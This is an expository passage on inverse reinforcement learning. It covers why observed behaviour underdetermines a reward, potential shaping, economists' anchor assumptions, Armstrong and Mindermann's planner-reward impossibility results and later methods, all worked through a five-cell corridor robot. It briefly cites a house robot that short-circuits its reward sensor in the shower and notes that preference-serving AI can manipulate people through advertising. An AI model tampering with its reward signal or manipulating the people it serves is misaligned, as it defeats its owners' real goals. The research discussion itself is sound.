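With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|S||A|$ rewards to find. The policy supplies $|S|(|A|-1)$ free probabilities, because in each state the last probability follows from the others. That leaves $|S|$ unknowns, one for each value $v(s)$. The corridor has ten rewards and five free probabilities, which leaves five unknowns. Adding actions wouldn't reduce that number. With 100 actions in each cell, there would be 500 rewards and 495 free probabilities, again leaving five unknowns.

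One of the five unknowns only adds a constant $c$ to every value. This adds $(1-\gamma)c$ to every reward, which doesn't affect any choice. The other four unknowns change which moves earn more than others.

The formula also means that this model always fits. Even if the robot's probability of moving right in each cell were chosen at random, the robot would be soft-optimal for the reward $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, as long as none of the probabilities was 0 or 1. Rawat and Rust call this the "trivial estimator". It is the soft-optimal counterpart of a reward copied from the policy.

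A learning algorithm can also return this reward if its designer allows it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a common method that searches for the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best achievable behavior. They prove that if the candidate rewards are the scaled logarithms of some set of policies, the method is equivalent to behavior cloning, which picks the policy in that set that makes the demonstrations most likely. Cao and colleagues similarly find that guided cost learning, another well-known method, can fit the demonstrations perfectly if its rewards may change over time, by returning $Q-V$, which is $\lambda\log\pi$, in place of the true reward.

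If the candidate rewards are restricted to weighted sums of a few features that the engineer picked, only some policies are soft-optimal for any of them, and the fit can be bad. For rewards of this kind, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, while earlier guarantees were of order $1/\sqrt n$. But their measure of error in the feature weights counts a mistake only to the extent that it affects the fit, so the distance between two sets of weights that give the same policy is zero. The faster rate therefore applies only to what the policy reveals about the weights.

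### Changes to a reward that leave the policy alone

The term $v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ in the formula is an example of potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Shaping starts from any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along a path, what each step adds on arrival cancels what the next step subtracts on departure. If the potential is bounded, the discounted total of these terms is $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every path from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the robot has no reason to behave differently. The formula of Cao and colleagues corresponds to the potential $\Phi=-v$, so the rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy are $\lambda\log\pi$ and every reward that shaping can produce from it.

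Shaping turns one of the two charger rewards we saw earlier into the other. We start with the reward that gives 1.111 for each step that begins in cell 5, and use a potential of 1.111 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. Moving from cell 4 to cell 5 now gives $0.9\times1.111=1$. Staying in cell 5 gives $1.111+1-1.111=1$, and leaving it gives $1.111-1.111=0$. The result is the other reward, which gives 1 for each move that ends in cell 5.

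More reward functions fit the same policy if the reward can depend on where a move leads. Suppose the floor in cell 3 is slippery, so that a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. One reward function gives 1 for arriving in cell 4 and nothing for slipping. Another gives nothing for arriving and 4 for slipping. Both give 0.8 on average, so as long as the floor stays this slippery, we can't tell from the robot's behavior whether it is rewarded for reaching cell 4 or for slipping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* calls any change that preserves these averages a redistribution over next states. The reward for an impossible move, such as jumping from cell 1 to cell 5, can take any value.

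The paper proves that two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy exactly when shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. The same is true of the version of soft-optimal choice that uses the plain $Q^*$ without bonuses. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible and only shaping remains. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the analyses by Ng and Russell and by Cao and colleagues left out rewards that depend on the next state, and so missed the ambiguity that redistribution creates.

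A perfectly optimal policy narrows down the reward even less. Suppose the robot always moves right, and the observer knows that this is its only optimal policy. The observer can choose any five numbers $\Psi(s)$ as the cell values. The reward for moving right in each cell must then be $\Psi(s)-\gamma\Psi(s')$, where $s'$ is the cell the move leads to. The reward for moving left can be anything that makes left worth less than $\Psi(s)$. All ten rewards can therefore vary separately within limits, whereas only five numbers are free for the 90 percent robot. The theorem for optimal policies generalizes this. A reward function fits if and only if there is some $\Psi$ for which the optimal actions in each state $s$ have value $\Psi(s)$ and all other actions have a lower value.

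A robot that makes more mistakes reveals more about its reward, because the frequency of its left moves shows how much worse left is, not just that it is worse. But this works only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula, and according to the paper, human demonstrations are rarely optimal or soft-optimal.

Even more reward functions can fit if we see only the robot's paths and don't know its policy in every state. The rewards in cells that an optimal robot never enters can be almost anything, as long as they don't make a trip there worthwhile.

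Other kinds of data leave different ambiguities about the reward. Suppose the observer instead asks a person which of two stretches of behavior is better, and the answers follow the same exponential formula, with the total reward of each stretch in place of $Q$. If the stretches can be of any length, including zero, the frequencies of the answers determine the reward of every possible move exactly. If the person never answers wrongly, the observer learns the order of the totals but not the distances between them. If the person compares only complete paths from a starting state, the observer again cannot detect shaping, provided the potential is the same in all starting states. The paths of an optimal policy leave the reward more ambiguous than almost every other source of data the paper covers.

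### The same gap in economics

Economists met this problem in dynamic discrete choice, where they infer preferences from a series of decisions by people who look ahead. Rawat and Rust attribute the negative result to several works, among them Rust's of 1994 and Magnac and Thesmar's of 2002. The economists' derivation starts from the ratio of two choice probabilities. With $\lambda=1$,

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

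So the economist can infer only the differences between the $Q$ values in a state from choices, not their level. The economist's problem is often harder than our observer's, because the economist may also not know the discount or the person's beliefs about the future. Economists commonly handle beliefs by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the actual transition probabilities, which the economist can estimate.

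To determine the rewards, economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. There are $|S|$ more rewards than free probabilities, and this assumption removes that many unknowns, so only one reward function fits.

The reward the formula gives depends on the anchor. Suppose the robot moves right with probability 0.9 in every cell, and an economist assumes that the reward for moving left is always 0. The formula gives every cell the same value, 23.03, and a reward of 2.197 for each move to the right. The robot seems to like moving right and not to care where it is. A second economist assumes that moving right gives a reward of 1 in cells 4 and 5 and 0 elsewhere, as in the charger reward. The formula gives negative rewards for moving left, from −0.30 in cell 4 to −1.47 in cell 1. This robot seems to want the charger and to dislike moving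 left by an amount that depends on the cell. Both rewards fit the policy perfectly, so the policy can't show which economist made the right assumption. Rawat and Rust warn that the anchor assumption is "far from innocuous" for this reason.

Sometimes researchers have good reason to assume a particular reward without relying on the behavior they are studying. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. That gave the researchers a reason, independent of the serves, to set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With this reward and some restrictions on what players can believe, they could infer what servers believed about their chances with different serves.

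### Finding the policy and missing the reward

Cao and colleagues also tested the ambiguity on a computer. They generated a random environment with ten states and five actions, gave it a random reward, and computed the soft-optimal policy for a discount of 0.95 and $\lambda=1$. Then they used an optimizer to search for a reward and a value function that reproduced the policy. They gave the optimizer complete information about the policy and the environment, so a lack of data couldn't explain any failure.

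From each of six random starting points, the optimizer brought the misfit close to zero within 2,000 steps. The policy it recovered differed from the true one by on the order of 0.0001, but the reward it recovered was wrong. By the count above, there were 50 reward values and only 40 free probabilities to constrain them, so the fit couldn't determine ten of the numbers.

In the second test, the optimizer also had to reproduce the policy that was soft-optimal for the same reward with a discount of 0.25. It consistently found the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before. The fitted policies differed from the true ones by on the order of one thousandth, a slightly worse fit than in the first test. Both fits were so close that an observer could not have told from their quality alone that one reward was right and the other wrong.

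### A second environment or discount

The second policy helps because a reward has to fit both policies. Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by a shaping term for that policy's environment. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if constants are the only reward changes that are shaping terms for both environments. Observing soft-optimal policies in such a pair determines the reward up to a constant, if any reward fits both policies.

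In the corridor, two discounts are enough, for example 0.9 and 0. A robot with a discount of 0 considers only the immediate reward, so two rewards that fit its policy must differ by an amount that depends on the cell and not on the move. To fit the policy for a discount of 0.9 as well, they must also differ by $w(s)-0.9\,w(s')$ for some function $w$. This difference is the same for both moves only if $w$ is equal in the two cells they lead to. The moves lead to cells 1 and 2 from cell 1, 1 and 3 from cell 2, 2 and 4 from cell 3, and 3 and 5 from cell 4. So $w$ is equal in all five cells, and the two rewards differ by a constant. The two economists' rewards produce different policies at a discount of 0. In cell 3, the robot that likes moving right would still do so 90 percent of the time, and the one that wants the charger only 62 percent.

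A change of discount isn't always enough. On a ring of six cells, every move leads from an even-numbered cell to an odd-numbered one or back. If we add 1 to the reward in all the even-numbered cells, every path from a given start collects the extra reward at the same times, so no policy changes at any discount. Cao and colleagues prove that a change of discount is always enough for one family of problems, close to Kalman's original one, in which the state responds linearly to the action with random noise and the reward is quadratic. In other problems, the observer has to check whether it is enough.

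Even when two environments determine the reward in principle, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward if the environments are nearly alike. The theorem also assumes that the reward is the same in both environments and that the robot is soft-optimal in both.

With a second environment, the model can also fail to fit the behavior, which may matter more than uniqueness. In the test with ten states, two policies together have 80 free probabilities, while the rewards have only 49 numbers that affect behavior (50 less the constant), so most pairs of policies have no reward in common. Finding a reward that fits both policies is therefore evidence for the model, which a fit to a single policy cannot provide.

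### Assumptions about the reward

When there is only one environment, the observer can get uniqueness by assuming something about the reward, such as that it depends only on the state. In the corridor, the argument we used for two discounts then shows that two state-only rewards that fit the same policy can differ only by a constant. Cao and colleagues show that this holds in any deterministic environment where steps like those we took from cell to cell connect all the states. The six-cell ring fails this test too, because the steps never connect an even-numbered cell to an odd-numbered one.

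The assumption rules out some policies. If the reward is the same for both moves, the log-odds of moving right in a cell must equal 0.9 times the value of the cell on its right minus the value of the cell on its left. At a wall, the cell's own value replaces the missing neighbor's. Adding these value differences for cells 2 and 4 gives the value of cell 5 minus the value of cell 1, and so does adding them for cells 1, 3 and 5. The log-odds must therefore have the same sum over both sets of cells. For a robot that moves right with probability 0.9 everywhere, each log-odds is 2.197, so the sums are 4.394 and 6.592, and no state-only reward makes this policy soft-optimal. This test is much stricter than the one for optimal policies, because matching exact probabilities requires satisfying equations, while making an action the best one requires satisfying only inequalities.

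A known end to the task can also help identify the reward. Suppose the robot starts in cell 1, its reward doesn't change during the run, and it knows the run ends after five moves. Its last move depends only on the immediate reward and on whatever it receives at the end. Earlier moves depend on more of the future, so the changes in its policy over the run give the observer the kind of information that a second discount would. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues to give conditions under which the policy over the run determines the reward up to a constant, provided the observer knows the reward at the end. The five-move corridor meets these conditions.

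If the reward may change during the run, the ambiguity returns at every step, because each step has its own free values. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by assuming that the reward changes rarely. Their algorithm works backward from the end of the run, keeping each reward for as long as it fits the policy and then switching to a new one. They prove that no reward with fewer switches fits, and that the algorithm finishes in a reasonable time even for long runs.

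If no switches are needed, the problem is the one with a fixed reward, and the conditions for a known end apply. Otherwise, several rewards may tie for the fewest switches, and the algorithm takes any one that fits each stretch. Shehab and colleagues also offer a different assumption, that the rewards at all times are combinations of as few features as possible. Both methods reproduce the observed policy exactly but may return different rewards. An observer would have to choose between them using information beyond the policy, such as knowledge that the task changed twice during the run.

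## Why behavior alone cannot be split into a goal and a way of pursuing it

All the results so far that narrow down a reward assume that the planner is known. But people rarely plan as well as those results assume. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who assumes good planning would have to conclude that she wanted to miss it. A more sensible explanation is that she underestimated how long the paper would take. To reach that explanation, the observer has to infer the planner along with the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone can't determine both.

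### Every reward fits every policy

The observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, so she can't learn anything from further watching. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and any planner is allowed.

By Theorem 1, for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$. The proof uses the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it is given. Also by the theorem, any planner that can return $\pi$ does so for some reward. A policy therefore rules out no rewards, and it rules out only the planners that never return it. For example, if the corridor robot moves right, its planner cannot be the one that always returns "always left".

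The planner in the proof ignores the reward, but other planners that fit the behavior do use it. Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for each move that ends at the charger in cell 5 and 0 for every other move, and its planner always picks the policy with the lowest long-run value. This robot also always moves right. Its values are the negatives of those we calculated for the charger-seeking robot, from −7.29 in cell 1 to −10 in cells 4 and 5, and no policy could do worse. A competent robot with the same reward would keep moving left and never receive a negative reward.

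Moving the charger to the left-hand end doesn't help us tell the two robots apart. The one that likes the charger now goes left to reach it, and the one that hates the charger goes left because that is now the worst thing it can do. In general, for any planner $p$ we can define a negated planner by $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R)=p\big(-(-R)\big)=p(R),$$

so the negated planner with the negated reward behaves exactly like the original pair, in every environment. This is why a second environment, which can determine the reward of a soft-optimal robot up to a constant, is no use here.

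We can also put the problem in terms of probability. To update on a policy, the observer needs the likelihood of that policy under each reward, which is

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p).$$

As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this is undefined until someone supplies $P(p)$, the probability of each planner. Suppose the observer considers only two rewards, liking the charger and hating it, and thinks them equally likely. She also considers only two planners, the best and the worst, and gives the best one a probability of $q$ regardless of the reward. After seeing "always right", her probability that the robot likes the charger is

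$$\frac{0.5\,q}{0.5\,q+0.5\,(1-q)}=q.$$

If she began 99 percent sure that the robot plans well, she is now 99 percent sure that it likes the charger. If she began with no opinion about its planning, she has learned nothing about which reward it has.

### The cost of optimizing the wrong reward

An observer may want to know the reward so that she can act on it, for example to build a household robot that gives its owner what he wants. The regret of a policy is how much less it earns than the best policy would:

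$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)=V^*_R(s)-V^{\pi}_R(s).$$

Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on this from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied agents that can't trust their reward signal. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. If any error is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower reading is false, or whether the shower really is good and the readings for baking cakes are false. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behavior as a corrupted signal of the same kind, with the unknown planner as the source of the corruption. The bound is

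$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)(s).$$

For any policy $\pi$, there is a reward under which $\pi$'s regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward.

The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. Whatever a policy earns under $R$, it loses under $-R$. If we add its regret under $R$ to its regret under $-R$, its own earnings cancel, and what is left is $V^*_R+V^*_{-R}$. This is the gap between the best and the worst policy under $R$, because the best policy for $-R$ is the worst for $R$. The two regrets add up to that gap, so at least one of them is half of it or more. Choosing the $R$ with the largest gap gives the bound. (Everitt and colleagues pair $R$ with $1-R$, because their rewards lie between 0 and 1.)

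Suppose someone takes over the corridor robot in cell 5 without knowing whether the charger is good or bad. The gap is 10. Staying at the charger has a regret of 0 if it is good and 10 if it is bad. Alternating between cells 5 and 4, starting with a move to the left, earns $0.9/(1-0.81)=4.74$ if the charger is good, so the regret is 5.26 if it is good and 4.74 if it is bad. No policy can get both regrets below 5. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a simpler example with two states, where only one state gives a reward and we don't know which. With no discounting, the best we can do is alternate, which loses half of the attainable value in either case.

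This bound describes the worst case and doesn't measure how likely it is. Someone with good reason to think that people usually like what they walk towards can expect to do much better. The bound also isn't very new. NeurIPS (2018) accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper and published the reviews. One reviewer saw little in this part that Everitt and colleagues hadn't already proved, and advised emphasizing the paper's other result, which is about simplicity.

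### Three trivial pairs

That result starts from three planner-reward pairs that anyone can build from a policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. The first, $(p_\pi,0)$, combines the planner that always returns $\pi$ with a reward of zero. The second, $(p_g,R_\pi)$, combines a greedy planner, which picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with the reward copied from the policy. The third, $(-p_g,-R_\pi)$, negates both parts of the second. For the robot that always moves right, the three pairs are as follows.

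| Planner | Reward for right | Reward for left | Loss per step compared with the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns "always right" for any reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first pair, all the information about the robot's behavior is in the planner, and in the other two it is all in the reward. The pairs also conflict on how rational the robot is. Under the first, it can't make a mistake because nothing matters to it, and under the third, it makes one at every step.

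### Why simplicity doesn't remove the trivial pairs

Results like Theorem 1 are common in learning theory, where they are called "no free lunch" theorems. If every hypothesis is allowed, we can't learn anything from data. The standard solution is to prefer simple hypotheses, which often makes learning possible. We might naturally hope, then, that the simplest planner-reward pair is the one we'd recognize as correct.

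Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K_L(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program in the language $L$ that outputs $x$. An observer who follows Occam's razor could give each pair a prior weight of $2^{-K_L}$, so each extra bit of program length halves the weight.

The measure depends on the language, and someone could design one in which the program for the correct pair is the single symbol "0" and the programs for all other pairs are very long. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann consider only those with short programs for a few basic operations. These include running a planner on a reward to get a policy, wrapping a policy in a planner that always returns it, copying a reward from a policy, and negating both parts of a pair. They call a language $c$-reasonable if turning a pair into one of the trivial pairs,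 or negating it, never adds more than $c$ bits to the shortest program.

The argument is then short:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the policy, and let $K$ be its complexity.
2. Run its planner on its reward, which gives the policy $\pi$.
3. Wrap $\pi$ in a planner that always returns it, and add a reward of zero. The result is the first trivial pair, and its complexity is at most $K+c$.
4. No pair that fits has a complexity below $K$, so this trivial pair is within $c$ bits of the minimum.

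The same steps with a different wrapping cover the other two trivial pairs, which gives Proposition 7. Proposition 8 shows that $(p,R)$ and the pair with the opposite reward, $(-p,-R)$, differ in complexity by at most $c$, because negating a pair in either direction adds at most $c$ bits.

How strong these propositions are depends on $c$. With the prior above, a difference of 3 bits changes the probability by a factor of 8, but a difference of 20 bits changes it by a factor of about a million, which is far from a tie. Armstrong and Mindermann don't calculate $c$ for any language, and they rely on intuition to judge whether a value is low enough. The same NeurIPS reviewer asked for an upper bound on the corresponding constant in the submitted version. A large value there would have made the results much less impressive.

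For opposite rewards, I think—no author needs to settle the size of $c$ in a case as plain as the corridor.

The program for the charger-seeking robot has to contain something like "maximize" and "1 at the charger", while the program for the charger-hating robot needs something like "minimize" and "−1 at the charger". The two programs are almost the same length. Control engineers often minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, and they routinely switch between such descriptions.

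Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting running time as well as length, on the grounds that brains have to be fast, would not rule out the planner that ignores its reward, since it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy planner is slower because it has to check every action against the policy, but they show how to avoid this if planners may read the program that computes the reward. Penalizing only complex rewards, or only complex planners, doesn't help either, since each trivial pair has one part that is about as simple as possible. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude all three trivial pairs, but not a pair that uses the first in half of the states and the second in the other half, which spreads the complexity over both parts.

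### What is proved and what is conjectured

A pair can be close to the minimum complexity without being the simplest, so the propositions don't rule out that the correct pair is the simplest of all. If it is, a strict preference for simplicity would find it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need the further claim that a "reasonable" pair, one that agrees with human judgments about when people are being irrational, is not close to the minimum. They call this Conjecture 9 and support it with three informal arguments.

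The first is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to include this bias, how strong it is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. From any pair, we can calculate how far the person's behavior in each state falls short of the best behavior. For the trivial pairs the shortfall is a constant, but for a reasonable pair it is a huge, irregular table of numbers.

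Their second argument is that judgments about rationality depend on who makes them. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If the policy doesn't determine these judgments, then a pair that matches them must contain information that isn't in the policy. Finally, they note that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

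In the version they submitted to NeurIPS, the claim was a theorem that rested on an explicit assumption about how complex these judgments are, given the policy. The reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified, but found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The published version has the conjecture instead.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Critics of the paper accept Theorem 1 and the two propositions but reject the case for the conjecture. They begin by applying the same reasoning to physics. Physicists also explain the history of the universe with a pair, initial conditions and laws. One trivial pair has empty initial conditions and a law that this exact history happens, and another has initial conditions that contain the whole history and laws that do nothing. Each is only slightly more complex than the simplest pair, because it can use the simplest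 pair to generate the history. The true laws are also complicated, and physicists have searched for centuries without finding them all. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

The critics also object to each argument for the conjecture. The complexity of the reasonable pair proves little, because the policy comes from a brain and is complex too. The pair's complexity matters only if there is a simpler way to generate the policy. A pair can also contain more information than the policy without being more complex. Any program that generates a policy has features that the policy doesn't determine, but the shortest such program is, by definition, exactly as complex as the policy. If people do have goals and pursue them with certain biases, describing those goals and biases may be the shortest way to describe what people do.

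One answer is that physicists mostly want to predict, and a trivial pair predicts perfectly well. An observer who only wants to predict a person's behavior doesn't need to split it either. The critics correctly reply that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, which requires the right division into laws and initial conditions. But physicists can set up many different initial conditions and watch the same laws act on each. The observer sees a person's planner act on only one reward and can't swap in another.

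Defenders of the paper also argue from the table of biases. The shortest program for the reasonable pair can generate both the policy and the table, so it can be as short as the shortest program for the policy alone only if there is a simple way to get the table from the policy. Nobody has found one. Critics say this begs the question, because if the shortest way to generate the policy is through the reasonable pair, the same program already produces the table. I don't think either side has settled this.

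 Conjecture 9 remains a conjecture, and the critics' alternative has no proof behind it either.

The objections are much weaker against Proposition 8. The critics answer that any theory can be rewritten with two changes that cancel out, and that scientists easily ignore such versions. But scientists can ignore them because the choice between versions has no consequences. If physicists swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" on all electric charges, every prediction would stay the same. The sign of a reward matters to anyone who wants to do more than predict. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues, who inferred Danish consumers' preferences about cars and calculated what would happen if Denmark lowered its very high tax on new cars and raised the tax on gasoline. They found that tax revenue would rise, carbon dioxide emissions would fall and most Danes would be better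 off. If we negate both the planner and the reward, the model predicts the same purchases, revenue and emissions, but it implies that most Danes would be worse off.

Using what people say doesn't solve the problem either, because speaking is also behavior. Someone might say that she'd be exercising instead of watching television if she were more rational. She may be describing her planner and her reward accurately, but her words also fit a planner that makes her lie about her reward or misunderstand it. If the corridor robot had a screen that displayed "I like the charger", the observer would still need a reason to believe it.

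Both sides also doubt that anything in a human brain divides neatly into a reward and a planner. If nothing does, people would still argue about which parts count as goals and which as mistakes, even with a complete and simple theory of the brain.

### Assumptions that behavior cannot supply

Yet people judge each other's goals and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behavior. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as approximately rational. They compare this need for assumptions to Hume's claim that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

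Looking inside the system might supply some of the information missing from its behavior. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob's confident betting suggests that his may be even stronger. She may want to win the money, or she may want to lose it to Bob because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. Alice calls, which is consistent with either motive, but the procedure in her head could help tell them apart. If it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates them from Bob's behavior and calls when they are below one half, she seems to want to lose to him.

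This only works if the quantity in her head is an estimate of her chance of winning, and we need assumptions to decide that too. We could also watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but to conclude anything from that, we'd have to assume that she pursues her goals sensibly when she is well informed.

The assumptions matter in practice because an AI system that serves people's preferences can also change their behavior. Suppose people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. In one pair, they are rational and really like the product when they have seen the advertisement. In another, the advertisement made them act against their preferences, which never changed. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both pairs fit the same policy, which includes what people do with and without the advertisement.

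### Learning the planner's mistakes

Shah and colleagues made an early attempt to find out how few assumptions are enough. They let a neural network learn the planner from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because the planner in the negated pair also plans the same way everywhere. So they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

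Shah and colleagues tested the method on simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Some demonstrators were optimal, while others were shortsighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged risks. Each also had a noisy version, for twelve in all. To score an inferred reward, they planned optimally with it and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward the resulting behavior earned.

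| What the method assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is soft-optimal | 79.7% |
| Rewards are known in some tasks, and the planner is learned from them | 89.5% |
| The planner is close to optimal, then adjusted to the data | about 86% |
| Planner and reward are learned together from scratch | 2.6% |

In the fourth row, Shah and colleagues first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the reward together. The last row omits that first stage, and the inferred reward is almost useless. But the method in the last row was the best at predicting the demonstrators' actions in new grid worlds with the same rewards and different walls. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4 percent of actions correctly, compared with 63.6 percent when the first stage was included. Omitting the first stage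 thus improved the predictions but made the inferred reward far worse, much as Theorem 1 would lead us to expect.

Because the network could only approximate good planning, replacing it with an exact planner raised the score for the optimal demonstrator from about 87 to 98.1 percent. But the exact planner was the wrong model for the noisy version of that demonstrator, and there the score was only 8.7 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, such systems would need to compromise between learning biases from data and building in known ones. Their demonstrators were all simulated, with known rewards, so the experiments don't show that either added assumption holds for people.

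### Demonstrators who are known to be imperfect

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) don't model the planner. They instead assume that, for each of several demonstrators, someone declares an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best behavior under the true reward. A reward is feasible if no demonstrator exceeds their limit under it. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of feasible rewards can only shrink or stay the same.

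The corridor example shows how the limit determines which rewards are feasible. Kim and colleagues use rewards that are at least 0 and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. Here, the reward for avoiding the charger gives 1/8 to each of the eight moves that don't end in cell 5. A robot that starts in cell 5 and always moves right earns nothing under this reward, while the best policy earns 1/8 at every step, so the average shortfall per step is 0.125. The reward is therefore feasible if we set the limit on this shortfall at 0.2, but not if we set it at 0.1. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from its behavior which limit is correct.

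A constant reward is feasible under any limits, because nobody falls short under it. To avoid returning one, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that most favors the demonstrators over a baseline policy. This adds a second assumption about who is doing well, because they must know or assume that the baseline is much worse than the demonstrators.

With these assumptions, none of the demonstrators has to be good. Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible rewards can come close to those that make the best policy optimal, if the limits are correct and the demonstrators' strengths together cover enough of the task. They tested this in a grid world with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. With one demonstrator, the best policy fell short by 0.389 on average under the inferred reward, and with 20 demonstrators by only 0.043. A standard method that assumes soft-optimal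 demonstrators improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the shortcuts that most demonstrators missed as unattractive.

They also trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools correctly. The trained model rated a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 percent with all five. The soft-optimal method averaged 32.3 percent, worse than the 50 percent that a constant reward would get.

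Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs on validation data. This check requires a way to recognize good performance without relying on the reward being inferred.

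## Why a perfect fit to observed behavior leaves the two explanations level

A perfect fit to a system's behavior leaves open which reward lies behind it, and also whether there is one at all. Suppose the model "it wants the charger" accounts for every move the corridor robot has made. That fit alone doesn't favor the explanation that the robot pursues a goal over the explanation that it just follows a rule, perhaps with some noise.

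1. How well a model fits a record depends only on the probabilities it gives to the recorded actions.
2. Every goal model produces a policy, and a policy model that states the same probabilities directly fits equally well.
3. For every policy, some goal model produces it.

So whatever fit a goal model reaches, some policy model reaches too, and the reverse is also true. The best fits of the two kinds of model are therefore equal. Bayes' rule shows what this means for an observer who compares a goal model $G$ with a policy model $H$ after seeing data $D$:

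$$\frac{P(G\mid D)}{P(H\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid G)}{P(D\mid H)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(H)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If $G$ and $H$ assign the same probabilities to the recorded actions, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. An observer who considered the goal model a quarter as probable as the policy model before watching the robot should still do so afterwards. Watching it for longer in the same corridor won't change the odds either, because both models also assign the same probabilities to every further move there.

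In practice, researchers rarely allow every reward. They might consider only rewards for reaching some cell, or weighted sums of a few features. Premise 3 then fails, because some policies no longer have a goal model. But premises 1 and 2 still hold, so the best policy model fits the behavior as well as the best goal model does, or better.

### Twenty moves by the corridor robot

Suppose the observer again places the robot in each of the five cells four times and records one move each time. This time, 18 moves go right and 2 go left, both from cell 1.

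One goal model is "wants the charger, errs 10 percent of the time". Right is the best move in every cell, so this model gives each right move a probability of 0.9 and each left move a probability of 0.1. The policy model "goes right 90 percent of the time" gives exactly the same probabilities. The logarithm of the likelihood, which is easier to work with than the likelihood itself, is

$$18\log 0.9+2\log 0.1=-6.50$$

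for both. A model that gave the whole record a probability of 1 would score 0, the highest possible value. The table shows three other pairs, all of which fit better.

| Goal model | Policy model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the charger, errs 10 percent of the time | Goes right 90 percent of the time | −6.50 |
| Wants the charger, soft-optimal with $\lambda=0.47$ | Goes right with probability 0.83, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.89 in cells 1 to 5 | −4.64 |
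| Doesn't care which way it moves in cell 1, prefers right elsewhere | Flips a coin in cell 1, always goes right elsewhere | −2.77 |
| Has a reward for exactly the recorded moves | Follows a table of the recorded moves | 0 |

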